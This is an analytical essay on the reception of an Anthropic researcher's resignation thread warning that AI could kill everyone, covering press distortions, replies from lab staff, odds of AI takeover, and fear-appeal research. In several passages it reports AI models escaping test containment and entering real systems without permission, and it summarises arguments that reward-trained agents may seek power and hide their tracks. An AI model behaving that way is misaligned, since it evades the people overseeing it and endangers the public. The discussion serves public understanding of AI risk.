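Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believe, and they could back him up. Leaving them out of the sentence removes his evidence and turns it into one young man's prophecy, which readers are used to dismissing. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens with "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", attributed to Coxon in quotation marks, and follows it with an old forecast of mass starvation by Paul Ehrlich that never came true. The comparison only works with the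 misquotation, yet the editorial quotes Coxon's actual sentence, including his colleagues' beliefs, a few lines later.

A few outlets made the warning milder. Fortune (2026) reported that "some" people working on AI believe it "could threaten human life" by the end of the decade, and PBS also used "some". That word is narrower than Coxon's and may well be more accurate, but threatening human life is far less severe than killing everyone. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) had no frightening words in its headline. By contrast, Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) called the thread an "alarming rant", which is unfair to its tone. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) treated his rough deadline as inside information.

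### How far it spread

Nearly nine-tenths of the views the post had by 13 September came in its first two days. Hopkins reported 104 million on 9 September, although the copy of the post at the end of the same newsletter shows 70 million, presumably from earlier that day. Axios then reported more than 115 million, and Forlini more than 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September. By 13 September, according to paddo, the post had 169 million views, 164,000 reposts and 790,000 likes, or about one like for every 214 views.

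Hopkins' copy and paddo's figure are both for the opening post, which makes an accusation but doesn't mention anyone dying. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces the post containing "kill us all", with 24.1 million views. The counts may have been taken at different times, but X clearly displayed the accusation several times as often as the "kill us all" sentence. Many people who know that sentence must have come across it in a headline, a television interview or somebody else's post.

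Coxon was on CNN the following evening, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini, who covers technology, saw a story from her beat come up for the first time in her career in a group chat with reporters who cover other subjects. One of them, an arts and culture writer, asked for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it".

### No documents, no names

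Forlini thought this was the right question and that Coxon hadn't answered it. She complained that the thread contained no proof, and no examples that the public or regulators could easily act on. He hadn't pointed to a project to shut down or a leader who should resign, shared any emails or screenshots, or suggested a new law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom she quotes, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

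Krietzberg is right that Coxon isn't a whistleblower, though Axios called him one in its headline. Whistleblowers expose hidden wrongdoing, and Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. That also weakens the demand for documents, because he couldn't leak evidence of something he hadn't seen. He was objecting to what the companies are openly trying to do. The Next Web points out that he never called their safety work fake, only inadequate given the pressure on it. The natural evidence for his claim about what insiders believe is insiders saying so, and some of them did within hours.

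That defence doesn't cover his claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. A single example, even an anonymous one, would have made this much more convincing. Leike's charge against OpenAI in 2024 at least led to a question about computing power that outsiders could pursue. Coxon left journalists very little to investigate at either company.

The complaint about remedies is weaker. Forlini treats the appeal to researchers as Coxon's main request and doesn't mention the temporary ban. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reported both the ban and his call for a coordinated slowdown. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* noted that his proposal broadly overlaps with Anthropic's position that AI developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate. He did propose a policy, but he put it in the sixth of seven posts. The opening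 post got most of the views, and anyone who stopped early would have missed the proposal.

Forlini still has a point about her friend, since an arts reporter can't ban the training of AI models. Other people on social media told readers to call their legislators. Coxon could have added that advice in one sentence, and it would have reached far more people.

Forlini also suggested that vagueness might have helped, because if Coxon could speak out without proof, others might feel free to do the same. The logic seems right to me, and it is also the principle behind the 22-word statement of 2023. More people can say they share a general fear than can confirm an accusation about a particular meeting, which only those who attended can do.

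When someone claims that AI will cause extinction, Hamiel wants to know how, and he thinks the usual answer is "nothing but vibes". Coxon listed some dangerous abilities, such as hacking and acquiring resources, but didn't explain how they would lead to everyone's death. Seven short posts leave little room for such an explanation, and when *AI 2027* gave one, critics could attack each step. Hamiel also considers self-improving superintelligence pure speculation. That is too dismissive given how much of OpenAI's research work AI agents were already doing, although their output doesn't show that the process will get out of control.

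Hamiel is least convincing on motive. He argues that AI companies profit from such warnings, which he has called the "human extinction humble brag", because investors conclude that anything capable of wiping out humanity must be powerful. That may be true of some chief executives, but Coxon had just given up his Anthropic shares. Hamiel also takes the companies' failure to silence Coxon as a sign that they like what he says. This proves little, because a company that tried to silence him would have looked as though it had something to hide.

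### Why this thread and not the others

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable resignation or joint statement about AI safety since 2023. People have offered several explanations for why it spread so much further than the earlier ones, and most are probably partly true.

The thread's wording is the obvious possible explanation for the attention it got. Lambert argues that "fear sells" because it is the simplest story, and Forlini credits Coxon's "authoritative confidence". Lichtenberg discounts this explanation because he considers Leike's post nearly identical, but Leike didn't write that everyone could be dead within a few years. However, the 2023 statement had also warned of extinction, in fewer words and with much more famous signatories. There was no milder version of the thread posted at the same time for comparison, so the effect of its bluntness can't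 be measured.

paddo thinks the reach "came from what happened in the replies". Earlier resigners met with silence from their former colleagues, whereas Hubinger agreed with Coxon 83 minutes after the thread began, in a post that itself collected 40.2 million views. On this account one person's complaint became something closer to an admission by the company's own staff. That explains very well why the story lasted. It is less good at explaining how the story started, because several of the endorsements that Zeteo collected came 16 hours or more after the thread, when it was already enormous. Some colleagues presumably spoke up because everyone was talking about it, so the reach caused endorsements as well as the other way round.

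Coxon also had help from the press. According to paddo, sceptics worked out that the Wall Street Journal's exclusive interview appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety advocates beforehand and asked them to spread the word. He also notes that Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign, and believes nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far it would go.

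Planning could plausibly explain the thread's fast start. Hinton's departure also began with a newspaper exclusive, and advocates have shared one another's posts for years. But if planning were enough to produce 169 million views, groups with far more money than a 27-year-old researcher would regularly reach that many.

The public had also become more receptive to warnings. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed over the summer that models had escaped containment during testing and entered real computer systems without permission. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says these incidents and AI's recent breakthroughs had since dried it out. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise says that incidents and warnings together brought a once-abstract risk to the centre of public debate.

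Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. In early 2026, trackers found Americans moving from an even three-way split on them to majority opposition, with the turning point in February and March. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates. In both Gallup and Economist/YouGov polling, at least 71 percent opposed a local data centre, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter.

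Although electricity bills have nothing to do with extinction, and X has users worldwide who don't pay American ones, people who already resent AI companies need less persuading that those companies are risking their lives. Lichtenberg's case is also stronger because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got about a million views.

Pachocki wrote for the same alarmed public as Coxon two days earlier, and from a far more senior position. *Pacing the Frontier* had done so six weeks before. Yet Forlini thinks Coxon's may be the first AI warning to break into the mainstream. Neither of the other warnings used the word "kill", and neither Pachocki nor any of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had resigned. It therefore seems that the thread needed an alarmed public but that its plain wording and Coxon's resignation made the difference. This comparison rests on three cases, so I wouldn't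 put much weight on it.

The remaining explanation is luck. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim, true or false, increasingly plausible because they keep coming across it, and then repeat it to others. In a related process, the information cascade, people copy each other for sensible reasons.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose people decide one after another whether to share a warning. They start with no opinion, and each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. If the first two people share the warning, the third can count two hunches in its favour. Even if the third person's own hunch is against it, the odds are still two to one that the warning is true, so they share it too. Everyone after them does the same for the same reason. The number of shares keeps growing, but shares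 after the first two add no information. If the warning is false, the first two hunches will both be wrong one time in nine, and the crowd will spread it anyway.

By this reasoning, we may learn hardly more from 164,000 reposts than from the first few. A cascade can start because of something as trivial as when X's algorithm picked up a post or which accounts happened to see it first.

Coxon's colleagues had their own knowledge of the labs and weren't just copying strangers, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a repost. paddo, borrowing a term from thezvi, calls their response a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a belief they already held once it seems safe to do so. Their agreement still isn't fully independent evidence, since they work and talk together all day, and Lambert, who thinks Coxon is sincere, describes people at the labs as operating with "a religious energy".

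## Replies from serving staff and the dispute over blunt wording

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on how to keep future AI systems under control. He endorsed Jacob Coxon's resignation thread the night it appeared, in three sentences and 51 words, and kept his job. According to Zeteo, his post got 40.2 million views, far more than the "kill us all" post he was answering.

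### Hubinger's 51 words

Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. In the last sentence he wrote that he believed Anthropic was doing its best. But he admitted that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to solve it.

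The post is more careful than it sounds, because "I personally think" presents the number as his own estimate and not his colleagues' view, which Coxon had reported without giving odds. But "more than 10 percent" is only a minimum, so readers can't tell whether he means 11 percent or 60.

"We" is vaguer still, because it could mean his team, Anthropic or everyone who builds AI. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* took it to mean Anthropic, reporting a warning "that his company believes" AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's reported reply neither endorsed nor rejected Hubinger's figure. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026), a spokesperson responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks.

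Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a more senior colleague of Hubinger's, had already named the same outcome in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026. He spoke of plausible scenarios in which AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", as NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports. "Non-zero" could mean one in a billion or nine in ten, so listeners could assume whichever they found easier to accept. Hubinger's wording ruled out the very low probabilities, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) allowed them again by telling readers that researchers had acknowledged "a non-zero chance".

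Other outlets kept the number but changed something else. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) merged Hubinger's first two sentences, and a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is strictly a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it will. Fox LA's *AI could wipe out humanity in a decade, researcher warns* gave the odds only in the text below the headline. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) made the worst mistake by calling Hubinger a former employee. The fact that he still worked at Anthropic was a large part of the news. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the company presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety and had largely escaped public criticism from its own researchers.

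Hubinger's admission that there is no plan may be the most important part of his reply, because he is better placed to know that than to know the odds of extinction. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* left the admission out of its opening sentence, which said he had "reassured the public" that the company was trying its best. That claim is open to question. The same week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had chosen not to give Britain's AI Security Institute its newest model to test before release.

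Hubinger told people that they had a fair chance of being killed and that there was no plan to prevent it, but he made no requests and didn't suggest anything they could do about it.

### The low risk from present models

Hubinger also wrote on X that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence, which might arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself, and said this was "happening faster than we thought". None of that is in the 51-word reply, so many people who saw the reply will have missed it.

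Ten accounts of his warning give a rough idea of how widely this qualification was reported. Four include it. A Sky News report carried by Gaydio has it in the second sentence, and Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) has it in the summary. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* also mention it. The other six, from The Next Web, Zeteo, Fox LA, the writer Cal Newport and Axios (twice), leave it out, and none of the ten headlines includes it.

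One of those Axios articles, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, included the caveat that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat". The caveat described Hubinger's position fairly, but it was out of date later that day, when a new OpenAI board member warned of catastrophe "in the very near term".

Hubinger had made the same pair of claims at length ten months earlier, in a 16-minute essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. He adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) from a document for Anthropic's staff and thanked 19 people for their comments. He wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude. He spent the rest of the essay explaining why he was nonetheless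 "very worried" about alignment in the future.

The admission that shocked people in September 2026 had been in the title of a public essay since November 2025. The essay gives a much better idea of what he thinks, but it was written for people who already cared about the subject. The reply reached everyone else, and it included his worry but left out the good news.

### Marks explains and Wolfe declines to guess

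Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, replied with five numbered points, noting that he was writing in a personal capacity. In the first, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He gave no percentage.

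He also explained points that Coxon and Hubinger had left out or mentioned only briefly. Developers carry on, he wrote, because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing against less responsible companies. They can't program an AI's behaviour like ordinary software, and AIs "frequently severely misbehave", as in the summer's breakouts from test environments. Existing methods can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but can't guarantee it. "Insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AIs so good at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

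That last point makes Hubinger's "no plan" easier to understand. Anthropic's researchers do have an approach, but it relies on AI to do the part they can't do themselves, and it's reasonable not to call that a plan. People who read only Hubinger's post might have thought nobody had considered the problem.

Axios, The Next Web and Newport all quoted or paraphrased Marks's first point and none of the other four. The Next Web also dropped the words in parentheses, which turned "extinction or something similarly bad" into extinction. Numbering the points made the thread easy to follow, but it also made it easy to quote the first point without the others.

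Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious about numbers, replying to Hubinger about three hours later, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". He saw several ways for AI to go badly and thought that, at the current "frankly terrifying pace", humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path between them.

This is arguably gloomier than Hubinger's estimate, because people who need to be quite lucky will probably fail, although Wolfe's bad outcomes include many that fall short of extinction. Zeteo shows his post with 506,000 views, about one for every 80 that Hubinger's got. Wolfe may have lost some of that audience because he refused to guess, which left no figure to put in a headline, and presumably also because his post was a reply to a reply.

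Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, did make a small request of the public. She wrote that there was "not yet a viable scientific plan" for the risks of self-improving AI and ended with "Please look up!" Like Marks, she noted that she was writing in a personal capacity. Zeteo asked how that could be when she had named both employers in her first sentence. The objection has some force. Writers use such a note to show that the company hasn't approved their words, but those words are worth reading because of the writer's job there.

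### Christiano's conditions

Paul Christiano once led alignment at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and published a statement of just over 600 words, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He saw "a meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

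He argued that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and that each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought this loop might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field had made in nearly a decade. He also argued that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate an agent to seek power and cover its tracks. If people build superintelligence before they have more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control" of it, and if that happens, "most people could die".

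Each step in Christiano's warning has its own hedge, and a critic can dispute one without disputing the rest. The Next Web reported the last step, that most people could die, but left out the condition attached to it. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, changed the outcome to extinction, which Christiano had never mentioned. He had written about loss of control and the deaths of most people.

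In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described these numbers as a way of stating his beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, "not a claim to have a model" that gives precise or stable answers. In his main text, "I expect" means that he thinks losing control is more likely than not once someone builds superintelligence without better alignment. If so, and the overall risk over three years is only 15 percent, the chance of someone building such a system in that time can't be much more than 30 percent. Although he didn't say so, much of his hope for the next three years must therefore rest on superintelligence arriving later than that, or on alignment improving first.

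The September reports by Axios, The Next Web and Semafor left out Christiano's estimate of 15 percent in three years, seemingly because it was in a footnote. Spread evenly, his estimate is about 5 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent for Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent in ten years. However, the two figures are for different outcomes, and Hubinger's true figure may be well above his minimum.

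In November Christiano spoke in Toronto and on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and his numbers were no longer in footnotes.

| When (2026) | Figure | What it is the chance of | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 4% | Losing control of AI within a year | None |
| September | 15% | Losing control of AI within three years | None |
| November | About 10% | An AI takeover in the next year | None given |
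| November | "Maybe 20 percent" | Being unable to live normally within a year because of misaligned AI | None given |
| November | 1 in 3 | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government existing within a year | Nobody slows down |
| November | "Something like a coin flip" | An AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the third figure, and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the fourth and sixth. The fifth comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Most of the figures don't conflict, because they are estimates of different things. For example, an AI that could overthrow a government might not try. Only the rise from 4 to about 10 percent looks like a change of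 mind, and he told the Toronto audience that the field's trajectory had been "extremely alarming" over the previous three to six months.

Wilkins confused some of this, as a reader easily could. The article opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". But Christiano gave those odds for the case where developers took the fastest route, so they are closer to the worst odds than the best, and his quoted sentence included no date.

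His most quoted line from Toronto, which has no number in it, is that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Gibbs (2026) quotes the sentence in full, but the headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, replaces the people in the room with "you". The claim is also less extreme than it sounds, because it only ranks causes of death, and the top-ranked cause can still be unlikely. If someone had a 25 percent chance of dying in an AI accident, 20 percent of heart disease, 20 percent of cancer, and smaller chances of everything else, an AI accident would be the most likely cause, but they would still have a 75 percent chance of dying of something else.

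By then he was asking the labs to stop their work on better algorithms. Constantin quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now". Patel explains that he wants the pause to last until the labs can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being improved, and the labs could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

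### Ten percent, in a lab and on an aircraft

The Boeing comparison in Axios fits Hubinger's post closely. In the comparison, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers the one-in-ten odds just before take-off, and adds that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make its next generation of aircraft safe. The article says AI researchers speak "a probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people.

Part of the difference is where the number comes from. Passengers assume that somebody has counted past failures, as with Hinton's bus. Nobody can count human extinctions, so a researcher who says 10 percent is reporting a degree of belief, roughly that extinction is less likely than not but foolish to rule out. Christiano makes this point about his own figures in a footnote, but Hubinger's post was too short for one.

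People also respond to the number differently. A researcher who hears an estimate of 10 percent might argue for 2 or 40 instead. A passenger who hears the same estimate from the head of safety thinks about getting off and wonders why the company is still selling tickets.

But the passenger isn't making a mistake. If 10 percent is someone's best estimate, it should affect their decisions as much as a 10 percent chance calculated from past cases, especially when the loss is so large. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies means 800 million expected deaths. Uncertainty about the estimate is a reason to investigate further, and perhaps to wait while doing so, but it shouldn't reassure passengers.

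In Axios' comparison, the danger is in the next generation of aircraft, which matches Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low. That also makes it fairer to him than most of the reporting was, though readers who picture themselves as passengers might miss the distinction.

Wilkins asks why anyone would keep working for the airline, and why people like Christiano, if they believe what they say, aren't "ripping the wires out of the walls". Marks had already said he hopes his safety research will reduce the chance of extinction, and Christiano wrote that he was joining the board because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. These reasons are coherent, but someone who wanted to stay in a well-paid or influential job would give the same ones, so listeners can't tell what the real motive is.

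### Was it marketing?

Axios found that people mostly saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and PBS noted that OpenAI was also preparing one.

According to Axios, critics say the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations, as Hamiel also charges, and to invite regulation that would suit the companies already in the lead. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a subtler method, which it calls safety-washing. A company's leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then reassure the public that they are the right people to build it safely, and quickly, before someone worse does.

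Hubinger's reply fits the first half of that description but not the second. A company that markets itself on safety gains little when its head of alignment science says, in a reply that reached 40 million screens, that the company has no plan for making superintelligence safe.

The visible effects over the following days didn't look like successful marketing either. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic's offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The Information wrote that the warning might complicate the offering. Investors may have privately concluded otherwise, and one week of news is too little to judge how the episode affected the share price of a company that wasn't yet listed.

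Staff mostly answered the charge by talking about their own money. Coxon had left before his Anthropic shares vested. Drake Thomas, who still worked there, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared, it's not galaxy brained marketing". ("Galaxy brained" is internet slang for overly clever reasoning.) Zeteo asked whether they would still burn their equity once the offering had raised billions.

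The question is a good one, because nobody had offered Thomas the trade, and a promise to give something up is easy to make when the conditions for it can't arise. Coxon's answer is stronger for that reason. Thomas's swearing may have been more persuasive than his offer, since no communications department would have written it. Some outside support came from Axios, whose reporters had been talking to dozens of people at these companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked".

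Most of this evidence is about sincerity, but the charge could hold even if the warnings are sincere. A frightened engineer can tell the truth and still make the product sound impressive. That would be a reason to discount what the warning implies about the company's value, though it wouldn't make the warning false.

### Newport's objection

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, takes the staff at their word and thinks their sincerity makes the warnings worse. As he reads it, representatives of an American company announced that they were building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident, and then "declared that they have no interest in stopping".

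Newport argues that "AI" is much too broad a word for the danger. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. The ones that caused the summer's break-ins also had hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed, and few or no limits on what the program would carry out, and they ran unsupervised for days. Newport thinks the companies could stop developing this kind of agent while losing almost no revenue. He suspects they carry on because of a quasi-religious hope of summoning superintelligence, so he rejects the marketing theory.

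His complaint about vocabulary is a good one. A legislator can't draft a rule from "AI could kill all humans" but could put a list of four properties into a bill. Warning that a bridge may fall isn't usually a threat, but Newport's word "threatened" isn't absurd if the engineer giving the warning is still building the bridge.

Newport is less reliable on what the staff had said. He quotes Marks's first point and then guesses why the companies continue, though Marks had explained this in his second point. Marks's fifth point, that many staff desperately want to slow down, contradicts the charge that they have no interest in stopping. Hubinger can't have been referring mainly to the agents of that summer, because he had called the risk from present models low.

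In a follow-up, Newport describes their fear more accurately, as a fear of superintelligence, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create it. He thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough and that many discoveries are still missing. The labs reply that AI will make those discoveries. Newport regards this as dodging the problem, but AI agents were already doing much of OpenAI's research, so the reply deserves more of an answer than he gives it. Their main disagreement is about what AI can become, and someone who agrees with Newport on that will find Hubinger's 10 percent deranged however Hubinger words it.

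### Six words on a book cover

The best-known blunt line about AI came from outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their book of September 2025 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an anniversary post that repeats the title, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that it was an instant bestseller, won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and ended up in the hands of Representative Brad Sherman, who held it up in Congress in January. (So8res is Soares's username.)

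The book's title is a conditional, like Christiano's warning, but is far easier to remember. Christiano wrote about building superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He only "expects" the loss of control, and says that afterwards "most people could die". The title removes the exception and the doubt, and changes "most people" to "everyone". The word "anyone" also rules out the idea that things will be fine if the right country or company wins, a point Pachocki and Marks each take several sentences to make.

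Some people who worry about AI want many more lines like it. One of them counted nine emails about AI safety in a single week, averaging 2,699 words each and together longer than Amodei's 20,000-word essay. One email urged readers to listen to a six-hour podcast. The person who counted them complained that most voters will give the subject a few minutes at best, and that nobody was writing for those voters. On this view, a campaign should begin with one shocking line, without caveats or even justification, and bring in the complications once the public is paying attention. The book's title could have been that line, but the safety community "killed all the momentum" by explaining that matters weren't so simple.

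The first objection to the line is that it may be false. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), an essay that takes nearly an hour and a half to read aloud. He argues that an AI with motives quite alien to ours could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter", meaning in situations where a failure would be disastrous. If he is right, somebody might build such an AI without everyone dying.

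Yudkowsky and Soares believe the title of their book, so they aren't exaggerating when they repeat it. Most of the insiders in this dispute don't seem to believe it. Hubinger and Marks work on alignment because they think it might succeed, so they would be saying something they consider false if they repeated it too. For them, shocking people first and adding the qualifications later would mean misleading people for a good cause.

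Exaggerating now and adding the caveats later could also backfire. *AI 2027* had its qualifications on the same website as the scenario, and newspapers still held it to the year in its title. An advocate who plans to add the caveats next year should expect the same treatment. Critics already suspect that warnings of extinction are deliberately exaggerated, and a movement that did this would prove them right.

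Transformer describes a related worry from a group of researchers, who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. They warned that a close-knit group of people who already expect rogue AI may over-interpret AI behaviour in the same way. They want more careful claims because they take the danger seriously. The article adds that AI safety researchers who bypass journals and peer review also give up some of the public trust these bring, so they have less trust to fall back on if a claim turns out wrong.

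A warning can be short and blunt without sounding certain, though both camps tend to treat the three qualities as inseparable. Hubinger's reply is short and uses the words "kill all humans", yet it also contains a probability, an "I personally think" and an admission of ignorance. The advocates of shock can fairly point out that his "low" for the risk from today's AI got lost because it was in another post, which is a reason to put the important caveat in the same sentence as the alarm. This can be done in 24 words: "Today's AI is low risk, but I think there's a more than 10 percent chance that its successors kill us all within a decade." Whether stating the uncertainty would make people less likely to believe him is a question for experiments.

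### What company review does to the wording

Company review can make insiders sound more cautious than they would choose to. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a text would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers who expect the company to refuse publication may not start the project at all.

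A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's review set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This counts against the theory that warnings of doom are marketing, at least at OpenAI, since a company that thought doom was good for sales would presumably have made such warnings easier to publish. However, the account comes from former staff who may have had their own quarrels with the reviewers, and OpenAI has since let its chief scientist publish a call for slowdowns.

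A safety researcher at another lab has explained that staff generally need permission to talk to journalists or go on podcasts, and keep it by not generating headlines about what a "safety researcher at company A" said. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. Staff can raise an alarming subject safely by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI that escapes from its data centre. The researcher considered this normal for a large company and advised audiences to assume that nobody speaking for one is being entirely frank.

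That is sensible advice for people who know to follow it. Others will hear an expert calmly using technical terms and conclude that experts are not alarmed. Some outsiders have therefore urged alignment researchers to add a plain sentence whenever they discuss their work in public, saying that the whole situation is crazy and that it would be better if everyone, including their own employer, stopped. The researcher expected that anyone who did this would soon lose permission to give interviews, and that senior managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them on more important decisions.

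A post on X from a personal account can avoid much of this. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's thread began, which would have left little time for an extensive review of his reply.

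## Experiments on fear, credibility and action

In his reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent and didn't ask readers to do anything. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly ones meant to get people to stop smoking, drive carefully or see a doctor. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do.

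### Threat first, then efficacy

The extended parallel process model is the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today, according to Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed it in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why some frightening messages fail.

In this model, someone who hears a warning first considers how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and likely, they become frightened and go on to consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could manage it themselves (efficacy).

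People who answer yes to both questions try to deal with the danger, for example by booking a medical test. People who answer no are still frightened, so they deal with their fear instead. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, calls these reactions controlling the danger and controlling the fear. According to ORAU's short guide, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, people control fear by denying the risk or distancing themselves from it emotionally. *Appeal to fear in health care* cites Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who found in 1953 that anxious audiences may stop paying attention, forget the message, play down the threat or turn on the person who delivered it.

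Coxon's thread scores very high on threat because it warns of everyone dying, and "our lives" and "the end of the decade" make the danger feel close to the reader. Efficacy depends on who is reading. A researcher at a lab can refuse to train the next AI system or ask colleagues to refuse, but Coxon named no remedy for the public. The model therefore predicts that the same seven posts would push some researchers towards action and many other readers towards denial.

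That prediction is hard to check by reading the replies. Some people who accused Coxon of marketing may have been managing their fear, but others may have thought his argument was bad, and treating all criticism of a warning as a symptom of fear would make it possible to dismiss any critic.

### What frightening messages do on average

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 samples in 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. In every sample, one group received a frightening message and a comparison group received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers combined whatever measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each study had used.

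Frightening messages had a modest effect, moving people an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in the frightened group would score higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected if the messages had no effect. Results varied a lot between studies, and some kinds of message worked better than others.

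| Kind of message | Average effect | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stresses severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
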